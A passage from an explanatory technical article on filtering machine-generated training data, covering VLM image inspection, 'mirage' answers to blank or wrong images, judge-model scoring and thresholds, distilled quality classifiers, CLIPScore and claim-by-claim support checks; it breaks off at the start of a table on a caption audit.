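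These rates don't measure the inspector's accuracy, because an inspector that rejected images at random could produce the same figures. Neither *Poplar* nor *BlendFusion* compares the inspector's decisions with those of human reviewers. *Poplar* acknowledges that the inspector can miss subtle defects and reject acceptable images, and releases the inspector's reasons for each rejection so that others can check them.

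There is indirect evidence that inspection adds something to pixel checks. Venkatesh and Velury compared their camera placement with cameras that ignored the objects. In one scene, a temple, 32% to 38% of the pictures from those other cameras passed the pixel checks, against 24% of the pictures aimed at objects. But only 3% to 6% of them also passed the VLM, against 15% for the object-centred ones. Judged by pixels alone, the worse method would have looked better. (The comparison may not be quite even, since a camera without a target can't fail the test for a missing target.)

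Inspection also changes the mix of images. The barbershop scene supplied 31% of all renders but only 7% of those that passed both filters. Emerald Square, an outdoor scene, supplied 16% of all renders and 39% of those that passed. A developer who wanted indoor images would have to render many more of them or find better camera positions.

Some teams also score images for visual appeal, but this can penalise an unfamiliar style. Venkatesh and Velury's finished dataset averaged 4.52 on a widely used aesthetics model, while ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset averaged 5.79. They attribute the gap mainly to the model's training on photographs, which lowers its scores for even well-formed renders.

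### Fluent answers about missing images

If a bad image gets past these checks, the generator may not report the problem. VLMs often answer questions about images they never received. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mirage", taken from earlier work by Asadi and colleagues, for answers that treat a missing or unrelated picture as if it were the right one. This differs from hallucination, in which a model invents details about a real picture.

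The test used 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. Each question was asked four times: with the correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from a different field. A judge model, GPT-5.5, assessed each answer alongside a caption of the image actually shown. An answer did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem with the image or described what the wrong image showed.

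Without extra training, the ten models produced mirages for between 45.0% and 88.2% of the black and wrong images. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did so for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from another field. When the prompt asked where the colon was most prominent in a black image, its answer was that the colon appeared most prominent in the upper right quadrant.

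These rates are probably too high. Among the 420 answers that people labelled, the judge flagged about 96% of the mirages, but only about 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages. If those figures applied to every model, the true range would be closer to 28% to 56%. This correction is rough because flags tend to be more reliable where mirages are common.

The ten models are also fairly small and mostly date from 2024 and 2025. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL had lower rates, at 38.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

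Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way VLMs learn. Training rewards a model for giving the expected answer, and many answers are predictable from the question. The researchers prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has an average training loss only *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) higher than the best model that uses it. This is the information the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known.

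Suppose a dataset asks what colour a banana is, and the answer is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise. Looking at the picture can then reduce uncertainty about the answer by at most 0.29 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if the two colours were equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise confident answers in those cases.

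If 1,000 of a pipeline's 100,000 images were blank or belonged to another record, the generator would, at the measured rates, write fluent but baseless answers for 450 to 882 of them. These answers would have a normal stop reason, fit the schema and contain no refusal phrase. A text-only judge would probably accept them, because they are plausible replies to the question.

The wording of the request can make this worse. When the team told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate on a separate development set rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. Pipelines often ask for direct answers because they are easy to store and compare. An option such as "image unusable" would let the model report the problem, although prompting can also make it abstain too often. An instruction to abstain when necessary cut the rate to 7.0%, but the model then failed to answer 38% of the questions that came with the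 correct image.

An embedding model can also block images that fit their questions poorly. With SigLIP, one such model, the mirage rate fell to 6.0%, but 25.8% of the valid questions went unanswered. A developer with plenty of easily replaced images might accept that loss, but it would be harder to accept with rare medical scans.

### Putting some bad images back

Removing every bad image can create a problem for the trained model. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples and tested it on the development set. The bad images in the mixtures came with replies that declined to answer.

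| Fine-tuning examples | Mirage rate | Valid questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Valid and blank images | 61.1% | 0% |
| Valid, blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% |

When trained only on valid images, the model answered almost every time, whatever image it was shown. Training on blank images taught it to decline them, but it still produced mirages for 92% of wrong images. Pairing refusals with valid images helped little, so the model apparently needs bad images in its training data to learn when to decline.

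The team's complete method, TIDE, first trains the model to tell the correct image for a question from incorrect ones, then fine-tunes it on the full mixture. On the 1,000 test questions, TIDE lowered the mirage rate to between 2.9% and 18.1%, depending on the model and the training run. It also increased unnecessary refusals. In four runs with the same model, the model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals.

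A developer should therefore remove accidental bad images, then add a controlled number of deliberate ones with replies that explain the problem. Like deliberate refusals, these records need a label that exempts them from the filters. The wrong images can be chosen at random, since this worked about as well as selecting them by field. A swapped image will occasionally show what the question asks about, but the team found only two likely cases when it checked its 3,000 same-field training pairs.

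## How does a judge model score an example, and how does the score become a decision?

A record can have a complete reply and a usable image but still contain a wrong, vague or irrelevant answer. Ordinary code can't detect bad answers, so pipelines send records to a judge model. The judge returns text, which the developer has to turn into a decision to keep or drop the record.

### One call to a judge

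*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. In the last step of its pipeline, Flow Judge, a grading model with 3.8 billion parameters, scores each pair using a rubric, a written description of what each score means. An answer gets 1 if it is irrelevant and 5 if it addresses the request without padding, vagueness or repetition. The pipeline keeps pairs that score 4 or 5.

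A judge's input limits which errors it can catch. In *DKL* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rated questions and answers about two books, seeing only the question and the stored answer. With that input, a judge can spot a muddled question but has to check facts from memory. Adding the source passage would let it check facts against the text, but would make the prompt longer for every call.

A detailed rubric leaves less room for interpretation. *CameraEditor* (2026) describes a model that changes the camera angle of a photo. The model's training examples include pairs of views cropped from the same panorama, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B grades each pair from 0 to 10 on five criteria. One criterion is whether both views contain a similar amount of information, and a pair with ten main subjects in one view and one in the other should score about 1 or 2. Another is clarity, which carries a heavy penalty if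 blur, haze or overexposure wipes out the detail in more than a fifth of an image.

The same rubric includes an instruction to use the full range of scores. Without one, a judge can end up using only one or two values on a ten-point scale. The judge in *DKL* gave the top score of 10 to 1,867 of 2,694 pairs (69%).

Some prompts also ask for an explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can affect the score only if it comes first, though one that comes after may still help a person audit the decision. OpenDataArena's *LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, the manual for a data-scoring tool, recommends putting the reasoning first for finer scoring. The tool's default setting skips the reasoning and requests all the scores in one call, which costs less. *CameraEditor* asks for each score before the reason.

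### Turning the reply into a number

A script has to find the score in the judge's reply. If the judge writes "I would give this answer 8 out of 10", a script that takes the last number will record a 10.

OpenDataArena avoids this by requesting JSON. Its program checks that the reply is valid JSON and that every required score is present and is a whole number from 1 to 10. By default, it retries failed requests up to three times and raises the temperature each time. A higher temperature makes the judge's output more random, so the judge is less likely to repeat the same mistake. Records that still fail go into an error log.

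The log is important because a missing score should not be treated as a low score. A script that replaced missing scores with zeros would drop every record for which the judge's reply was malformed. Those records may have something in common, such as code or quotation marks that break the JSON.

### Reading the score from token probabilities

A printed score hides how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. If the API returns these probabilities, a program can average the possible scores, weighting each score *k* by its probability *p*(*k*):

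*s* = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*).

The table shows two invented records for which 4 is the most likely score.

| | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Printed score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Record B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.6 |

A and B tie on the printed score, but the weighted score ranks A higher. The weighted score helps most when many records share the same printed score. A developer who wanted the best 10% of the pairs in *DKL* could not find them from the printed scores, because 69% of the pairs tied for the highest score.

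The threshold has to change with the scoring method. A record with a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3 gets a weighted score of 3.9, so a cutoff of 4 would drop it even though 4 is by far its most likely rating.

The method has practical limits too. Some APIs don't return token probabilities. On a ten-point scale, some models write "10" as two tokens, and the first is "1", which is also the worst score. If the judge reasons before scoring, its reasoning may largely determine the score before it writes the number, which pushes one probability close to 1. A developer can instead run the judge several times and average the results, at several times the cost.

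### Comparisons, checklists and fresh answers

A judge can also compare two records and pick the better one, instead of scoring each separately. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered this for rating training documents in *DataMan* but decided against it, partly because it takes far more model calls. Scoring 1,000 documents individually takes 1,000 ratings, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 999,000 comparisons. The earlier method they examined also repeats each comparison 40 times to measure how strongly the model prefers one document.

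That figure overstates the number of comparisons needed, because sorting doesn't require comparing every pair. If the judge is consistent, sorting 1,000 documents takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. A more basic problem for filtering is that comparisons don't show whether an answer is good enough to keep, because the better of two bad answers still wins. Comparisons suit a developer who wants the best of several answers to one question.

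Peng and colleagues also ranked 58,824 documents using both pairwise comparisons and single ratings. The ten documents in the middle of the pairwise ranking had nearly identical pairwise scores, but their single ratings ranged from 3 to 5 out of 5. The researchers concluded that single ratings capture differences that comparisons miss. But ten documents are too few to confirm this, and noise in the ratings could produce the same spread.

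A checklist replaces the score with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the question is ambiguous. The developer can see why a record failed and correct one faulty check without changing the others. But a short checklist can't rank the records that pass.

A model can also answer the question without seeing the stored answer, and a program can then compare the two answers. Li and colleagues did this for their questions about scientific figures. This prevents the stored answer from influencing the model, but a correct record will fail if the question is too hard for the model.

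Having models answer a question without its image can also show whether the question needs the image. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, describes DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of test questions about images. The team gave 27 VLMs each question without its image. For most open-ended questions, a correct answer from one model was enough to remove the question. One removed question asked for the colour of a toilet, which a model can guess is white.

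That rule would fail for multiple-choice questions. With four options and 27 models guessing at random, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (3/4)<sup>27</sup>, or 99.96%. The team therefore allowed more correct answers, up to about six for some multiple-choice sets. But random guessing would produce more than six correct answers on about 53% of four-option questions. Real models don't guess independently, so the actual rate will differ, but a limit so close to chance probably removed many questions that do need the image. Across all categories, this step removed 54% of the questions.

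### How wording affects strictness

DatBench next looked for questions with faulty answers. If all 27 models got a question wrong with the image in view, GPT-5.2 examined the image, the question and the stored answer. It then marked true or false whether the stored answer was wrong, whether the question was ambiguous and whether the image had too little detail. If it marked any of them true, DatBench removed the question.

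In the prompt, the team instructs the judge to mark the stored answer as wrong when in doubt, because they would rather lose a good question than keep a bad one. The prompt also includes the information that no current model had answered the question correctly, which may itself make the judge more likely to reject the answer.

The judge removed 42% of the questions about spatial reasoning but only 1.3% of those about counting. Most of that gap comes from how many questions in each category reached the judge. The prompt's wording can't explain the gap, because it was the same for both categories.

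| | Spatial reasoning | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8,462 | 39,080 |
| Sent to the judge | 4,153 (49%) | 802 (2%) |
| Removed by the judge | 3,560 | 491 |
| Removed, as a share of those sent | 86% | 61% |
| Removed, as a share of all questions | 42% | 1.3% |

The judge removed most of the questions it examined in both categories. Some of the removed questions must have been bad, since the judge was only given questions that every model had failed. To measure the effect of the prompt's wording, a developer would have to run the judge on the same questions again with a neutral prompt. A few hundred records would be enough to show a large difference.

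The separate fields are useful for checking explanations. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* attributes the spatial removals mainly to poor image resolution. But the judge marked 3,285 of the removed questions as ambiguous, 2,639 as having a wrong answer and only 1,775 as needing a sharper image. (Many questions had more than one mark.)

### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed cutoff, such as 4 out of 5 in *FineInstructions* or 10 out of 10 in *DKL*. It is easy to explain, but its meaning depends on the judge. If a developer switches to a judge that gives lower scores, a cutoff of 7 may remove twice as many records.

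Even a strict cutoff misses some errors. The perfect-score rule in *DKL* removed about 71% of the badly formed pairs that people had identified.

To test the effect of their own cut, Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered pairs from two collections of documents.

| Test | Smaller collection, unfiltered | Smaller collection, filtered | Larger collection, unfiltered | Larger collection, filtered |
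|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (mixed questions, % correct) | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MixEval-Hard (% correct) | 20.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 (open-ended requests, out of 10) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

When their answers were compared directly, the filtered model beat the unfiltered one 61.4% of the time on the larger collection but only 46.5% on the smaller one. The team concludes that filtering helps overall, and the filtered models did win more often than the unfiltered ones against all six rivals trained on other versions of the same documents. But there is little sign that filtering helps on factual questions. MixEval has 4,000 questions, so even the gain of 1.6 points could be chance.

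A developer can also keep a fixed share of the records, such as the top 10% by score. The developer then knows how much data will remain and can change judges without choosing a new cutoff score, as long as both judges rank records similarly. But the rule keeps 10% of the records whether nearly all of them are good or nearly all are bad. It can also leave too little data. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes training runs on the top 10% and 20% of web text in several languages. Arabic had so little text left that the team repeated it ten times for the 10% run and five times for the 20% run.

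The most informative way to choose a cutoff is to compare the judge's scores with human labels. Suppose people label 400 records and find 300 good and 100 bad. The developer can then count how many good and bad records each cutoff would keep.

| Keep scores of at least | Good records kept | Bad records kept | Good records lost | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 290 | 55 | 3% | 16% |
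| 7 | 276 | 36 | 8% | 12% |
| 8 | 240 | 18 | 20% | 7% |
| 9 | 150 | 6 | 50% | 4% |

A developer who can accept up to 10% bad records would choose a cutoff of 8 and lose a fifth of the good ones. With a sample this small, the true share of bad records at that cutoff could be from about 4% to 11%, so it is worth labelling a second sample. This also guards against choosing a cutoff that happened to work well on the first sample.

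Some projects accept much larger losses of suitable data. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a training set limited to what American children learn by the end of fifth grade. In two tests, its filters kept only 35% to 42% of suitable documents but let through almost nothing more advanced. Such strict filtering makes sense here because a lost reading exercise is easy to replace and one advanced document could undermine the dataset's purpose.

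### Combining several scores

If a judge gives several scores, the developer needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a record scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3, and the passing threshold is 7. The record passes if the rule uses the mean, which is 7.8, but fails if it uses the minimum, which is 3. A geometric mean, which penalises low values more heavily than an ordinary mean, gives 7.2, so the record still passes.

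When a record gets four high scores and one 3, the right rule depends on what the 3 measures. If it measures factual accuracy, high scores for style and structure don't make the record fit for training. If it measures richness of detail, the record may be a good short answer.

*CameraEditor* uses the minimum of the judge's scores. A pair of views with nothing in common is useless for learning about camera angles, however sharp and detailed the pictures are. The prompt asks the judge to find the minimum itself and warns that scores of 6, 8, 4, 9 and 9 must give 4, not 6, which suggests that the model had made this mistake. The judge doesn't need to do this step, because a line of code can find the minimum without error.

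False alarms add up under the minimum rule, as they do with the seven defect checks in *Poplar*. If each of the five scores had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly low, about 23% of good records would fail. One remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each score, for instance 8 for accuracy and 5 for style.

In *DKL*, the judge combines accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness into a single rating. This keeps the judge's reply short, but the developer can't see which of the four kept a record from getting a 10, or apply a different rule later without running the judge again.

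### Adding a second judge

A developer can also send uncertain cases to a stronger model. In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with AI assistants in which the user's last question was predictable from the earlier ones. They used simple rules to cut one public collection to about 148,000 conversations. GLM-5 then labelled each one "keep", "uncertain" or "drop" and gave a reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the "keep" and "uncertain" conversations with access to GLM-5's reasons.

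GLM-5 sent 29,200 conversations to Gemini, the stronger judge, which confirmed 21,000 of them (72%). In a second collection, Gemini confirmed 4,700 of 6,100 (77%). It therefore rejected about a quarter of the conversations it received. Those conversations included uncertain cases, so Gemini may have overturned a smaller share of GLM-5's outright "keep" labels.

This arrangement saves money because the second judge only has to read a fifth of the conversations, but it can only correct the first judge's mistake of keeping bad ones. Gemini never reviewed the roughly 119,000 conversations that GLM-5 had dropped, so any good ones among them stayed out. The team recovered some material by cutting longer dropped conversations back to the last predictable question, which added 6,700 conversations to the first collection and 1,200 to the second. Developers without a similar method could send the second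 judge a random sample of the dropped conversations to estimate how many good ones the first judge is losing.

### Training a small classifier on a judge's scores

Even a cheap judge costs too much to run on the largest collections. *LittleLearner* estimates that judging every document in FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices.

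FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, popularized a method that takes less compute. Its developers had a large model rate a sample of web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings and ran it on the rest. Training a small model to imitate a large one is called distillation. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) describe this recipe in *propella-1* as the dominant approach to model-based filtering since FineWeb-Edu's release.

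*From Data to Device* (2026) applies the recipe to German. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters rated 1.4 million web documents from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A smaller model converted each document into an embedding with the numbers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>. Linear regression then found the weights that best reproduced the judge's ratings:

predicted score = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>.

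Scoring a new document requires computing one embedding and a short sum, without generating any text. The team kept documents that scored at least 2 and had a model rephrase those scoring between 1.5 and 2, which saved some that a plain filter would have dropped.

Other teams have used smaller samples. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports 700,000 judged documents for Portuguese, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports 320,000 for Hindi. Both projects scored toxicity separately from educational value because a well-written lesson can still be toxic.

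Classifiers of this kind suit some qualities better than others, because an embedding mainly captures what a text is about and how it is written. Two chemistry lessons that differ only in the boiling point they give for water would have almost the same embedding, and so almost the same score. A score for educational value can also favour certain subjects. Idahl and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu's filter preferred history and science to entertainment, business and travel, and that a legal analysis with careful reasoning may score poorly because it isn't written as a lesson.

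The propella-1 family of small language models labels 18 properties of a document instead of giving one score, so a developer can select documents with strong reasoning, little advertising and no personal data. Large models labelled the training examples using a prompt of about 14,000 tokens, but the trained small models need only about 800 tokens of instructions. Some APIs refused to label problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand. When the models run, the software blocks any token that would break the required format, so the pipeline needs no retries for malformed output.

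The largest version, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored lower, although the measure compares labels with another model's rather than with people's. The 4-billion-parameter model labels a million documents in 10.3 hours on one H100 AI chip. In one run on 3,936 older chips, it labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. The team has released more than three billion sets of labels.

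*DataMan* used a similar method earlier. GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents on 14 criteria at a cost of $13,858, or about 39 cents per document. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to reproduce the ratings and matched the overall score on 81.3% of test documents. It then labelled a collection of 447 billion tokens.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a way to filter documents without a trained classifier. The program groups documents with similar embeddings into clusters, and a judge model labels a few from each as good or bad. If nearly all get the same label, the program applies it to the whole cluster. Otherwise, it splits the cluster and samples again. The method needs few judge calls when good and bad documents fall into separate clusters, but many more when they don't.

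In each of these methods, the judge's mistakes affect far more documents than the ones it read. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), randomly flipping some of a classifier's keep-or-remove labels, to simulate a less accurate classifier, made the filtering substantially worse. In a separate test with low-quality training labels, classifiers that label individual tokens still performed well, but those that label whole documents did not. Since the sample the judge reads is a tiny fraction of the collection, a developer can usually use a better judge for it or get a second judgment on each document.

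## How do graders measure whether text matches an image and whether a claim is supported?

A match score rates how well a whole text fits an image, which a general quality rating doesn't show. A support check is more detailed because it tests each claim separately, using evidence from the image or a source text. If a caption mentions three dogs and the image shows two, the match score may still be high, but the claim about the number is unsupported.

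### Measuring match with embeddings

The best-known match score comes from *CLIPScore*, by Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021). It compares CLIP's embeddings of the caption, *c*, and the image, *v*. The score depends on the cosine, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0), where cos(*c*, *v*) = Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> / (|*c*| × |*v*|).

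Suppose the caption's embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the image's is (1, 2, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each embedding's length, the square root of its summed squares, is 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and even well-matched pairs usually score only about 0.3.

The factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over a wider range. Some software multiplies the cosine by 100 instead, so the same pair can score 0.24 (the raw cosine), 0.6 or 24. A developer who copies a threshold from another project has to check the scale first.

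CLIP's weaknesses come largely from its training, in which it has to match each image in a large batch from the web to the right caption. The wrong captions usually describe something else entirely, so recognising the main objects is normally enough. A batch seldom contains both "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog", so training does little to teach the model to tell them apart. The same is true of three apples and four apples, or a cup on a table and a cup under it. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues made this argument in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (2023), where they found that the models are not very sensitive to word order.

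Long captions cause a different problem, because CLIP reads at most 77 tokens. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework*, the project that downloaded hundreds of millions of web images for recaptioning, produced new captions for the CC12M web image collection that average 231 tokens. Oh and colleagues found that 99.97% of these captions exceed CLIP's limit. Software that cuts the text at the limit would score a typical caption on only its first third.

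LongCLIP, a version of CLIP, reads up to 248 tokens, but the cut-off still affects its results. Oh and colleagues tested how often it could pick an image's own caption out of 4,494. With full captions, it succeeded for 90.8% of images using the new captions and 90.7% using an older set. When they cut every caption to 64 words, the rate fell to 85.9% for the new captions and 89.7% for the older ones, so truncation alone put the new captions 3.8 percentage points behind.

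### A threshold that removed six pairs

A match filter has little effect if almost every image-caption pair scores above its threshold. In *SD-MAR*, Yuan, Bhabesh and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images that show a change, such as a fresh apple and the same apple covered in mould. They removed images that didn't fit their captions, using a CLIP score threshold of 15, where the scores are apparently cosines multiplied by 100.

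| Type of change | Image pairs | Removed | Average score of first image | Lowest score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 2,074 | 6 | 21.4 | 15.1 |
| In space | 2,990 | 0 | 24.8 | 16.3 |
| In emotion | 937 | 0 | 22.6 | 17.1 |

The filter removed 6 of 6,001 pairs, or 0.1%. The rate could be this low because nearly all the images fit their captions or because the threshold was too low to catch mismatches. A developer can check by shuffling the captions, so that each image gets one written for another image, and scoring the shuffled pairs. If many of them score above 15, the threshold is too low.

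A higher threshold might still fail on the spatial pairs because their captions describe details like rotation and clustering, which CLIP handles poorly.

Yuan and colleagues later inspected 300 random examples and judged about a third to be ambiguous, often because more than one of the multiple-choice answers was plausible. Ambiguity was the main problem found, and no threshold on the CLIP filter could have caught it, because the filter compared images with captions and never processed the questions or answers.

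### Asking a VLM about the match

A VLM processes the caption and the image together, so it has a better chance of correctly identifying who is chasing whom. It can also check text other than captions. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to assess whether each instruction in their collection was logical, answerable and related to its image.

In *Genixer*, Zhao, Zhou and Shou (2023) describe an early VLM filter with an adjustable threshold. They showed Fuyu, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, an image with a machine-written question and answer, and asked whether the pair was true for the image. They kept a record only if Fuyu gave "Yes" a probability above 0.7, which cut 1.4 million records to 915,000.

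*Trust the Model* (Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to train a small model to judge how well captions match images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first scored 5,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 10 and explained each score, and people reviewed the results. Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, was then trained to imitate the scores and explanations.

The team ran this small judge on 20,000 web pairs and kept the roughly 3,500 that scored 9 or 10. In a separate sample of 4,994 pairs, 65% scored 7 or 8, so lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 would have raised the share kept from 19% to 84%.

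To check the judge, Toibazar and colleagues compared the kept pairs with a random set of the same size. The average CLIP cosine similarity was 0.313 for the kept pairs and 0.297 for the random ones. With thousands of pairs in each set, the difference is almost certainly real, but it is small. The reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 for individual scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a kept pair would score higher than a random pair only about 61% of the time.

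A deeper problem is that this method uses one grader to test another. If the judge and CLIP both give high scores to captions that name the main objects, their scores will agree even where both fail to detect a wrong count. For a better test, a developer could take captions that people have approved, change "two" to "three" or swap "left" and "right", and see whether the judge's score falls.

The random set was also of little use in this comparison, because a random sample should have about the same average as the full collection (0.298). It would have been more useful for testing the captioning models. The team trained one on the kept pairs and another on all 20,000, and Gemini preferred the first model's captions for 297 of 500 images. Without a third model trained on the random set, it is hard to say how much the choice of pairs contributed. Gemini had also supplied the scores used to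 train the filter.

A different approach measures how much the image helps a model predict the caption. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, adapt a measure called grounded perplexity gain. A VLM calculates the probability of each token *y*<sub>t</sub> in the caption twice, once with the image *I* and once without it. The gain is the sum of the differences over the tokens that carry content:

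gain = Σ [log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *I*, earlier tokens) − log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens)].

Suppose a caption describes a car as red. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.05 without the image and 0.8 with it, the word adds log 16, or about 2.8, to the score. The probability of "wheels" in "four wheels" might rise from 0.9 to 0.95, which adds only 0.05 because the word is easy to guess without the image. If the caption wrongly calls the car blue, the probability of "blue" might fall from 0.05 to 0.001, which subtracts 3.9.

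This measure gives credit for details that only the picture could supply, but it requires token probabilities and tends to increase with caption length. Two or three correct details can also outweigh a false one, as in CLIPScore or a rating out of 10.

### Splitting a text into claims

A pipeline can find the false part of a text by breaking the text into claims and checking each one. Suppose the caption is "Three brown dogs beside a shop sign reading OPEN", and the image shows two brown dogs next to a sign half hidden by a door. A language model receives only the caption and lists the claims in it. A script turns each claim into a question, and a VLM answers the questions from the image.

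| Claim | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are three dogs | Are there three dogs? | No | Unsupported |
| The dogs are brown | Are the dogs brown? | Yes | Supported |
| The dogs are beside a shop sign | Are the dogs beside a shop sign? | Yes | Supported |
| The sign reads OPEN | Does the sign read OPEN? | Can't tell | Uncertain |

Half of the claims are supported, a quarter are unsupported and a quarter are uncertain. The pipeline could drop the record, or it could save an otherwise good caption by asking a model to correct the number and leave out the lettering.

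Dropping every caption with an unsupported claim would wrongly reject detailed captions most often, because each claim is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge independently rejected 2% of true claims, an accurate caption would fail about 8% of the time with 4 claims and 26% with 15. Limiting the share of unsupported claims instead would treat long and short captions more evenly, but a 10% limit would allow one false claim in a caption with 15.

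Checking an image by asking questions about it began as a way to test models and was later used to filter data. In *TIFA* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues had a language model write questions from an image generator's prompt and a second model answer them from the resulting image. The score was the share of correct answers.

Some questions about an image make sense only if the answer to another is yes. Asking about a dog's colour when the picture contains no dog can produce a random answer. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (DSG; Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting each question to one fact and recording which questions depend on which. If the answer to "Is there a dog?" is no, that also settles the questions about the dog's colour and position.

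In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues split machine-written biographies into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported.

### Checking claims against a text

To check a claim against a text source, a checker has to find the relevant passage, which may be one sentence in a long document, and decide whether it supports the claim. Some checkers are small models trained only to judge whether one text follows from another, and others are general language models prompted to do this. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a checker with 770 million parameters that roughly matched GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of the cost. Both scored about 75% when accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims were averaged. Newer models probably do better.

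Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, show how well general models can check claims under fairly easy conditions. They collected 6,448 short answers to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. Each question came with a Wikipedia page that should contain the answer, and a program picked the three most relevant passages of about 120 tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then separately labelled every claim as correct or incorrect.

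The team split the answers into claims with a simple program rather than a language model. The program starts a new claim at punctuation and at common words such as "the" and "was". It takes 0.2% of the time needed to write the answers and gives the same result every time, but many of the pieces are fragments that make sense only in context. In "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", for example, the annotators were supposed to mark only the name as incorrect.

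Labelling all 34,145 claims with both models cost about $50. The team's human annotators labelled about 350 claims an hour, so one person would have needed almost 100 hours to label them all once.

The two models agreed nearly as well as two people did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.753 for the models and 0.797 for the people. Dentan and colleagues then kept only answers on which the models agreed about every claim. For these answers, the models' labels had a kappa of 0.82 with one person and 0.85 with the other. These two values describe the easier claims, since the filter had removed 39% of the total.

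The agreement rule also favours short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to disagree. The answers it kept averaged 4.3 claims, and the ones it removed averaged 8.5. (The paper gives 5.3 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering.) Using the same rule to choose training data would gradually train a model to write shorter answers.

At first, the annotators could also choose a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims. The team dropped this label because the models rarely chose it and it caused most of the disagreements. That made the labels more consistent, but it required a yes-or-no answer even when the passages didn't settle the claim. Many of the remaining disagreements between people and models involved facts missing from the Wikipedia page.

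A simpler approach is to skip the source and use the generator's token probabilities to flag uncertain claims. Dentan and colleagues tested several such methods and found none that could replace a check against the source. The best one caught 48% of the false claims while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones, and it took longer to run than generating the answers did. Some much faster methods did only slightly worse.

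### An audit of recaptioned images

The most detailed application of claim checking to image captions is an October 2026 audit by Oh and colleagues. They had recaptioned about 490 million images with a Qwen model. To find out whether the new captions were better than existing ones for the same images, they audited roughly 5,000 captions from each set.

The audit cut every caption to its first 64 words so that longer captions wouldn't have an advantage from making more claims. A large Qwen model then read the text alone and listed claims of eight types, such as objects, counts, relations and lighting. A script turned each claim into a question with fixed wording, such as whether the image supports "dog: brown". The same Qwen model and Gemma 4, a Google model from a separately trained family, each answered from the image with yes, no or uncertain. "No" covered both claims that the image contradicts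 and claims for which it shows no evidence.

| Image collection | Existing captions, rejected by Qwen | Existing captions, rejected by Gemma | New captions, rejected by Qwen | New captions, rejected by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
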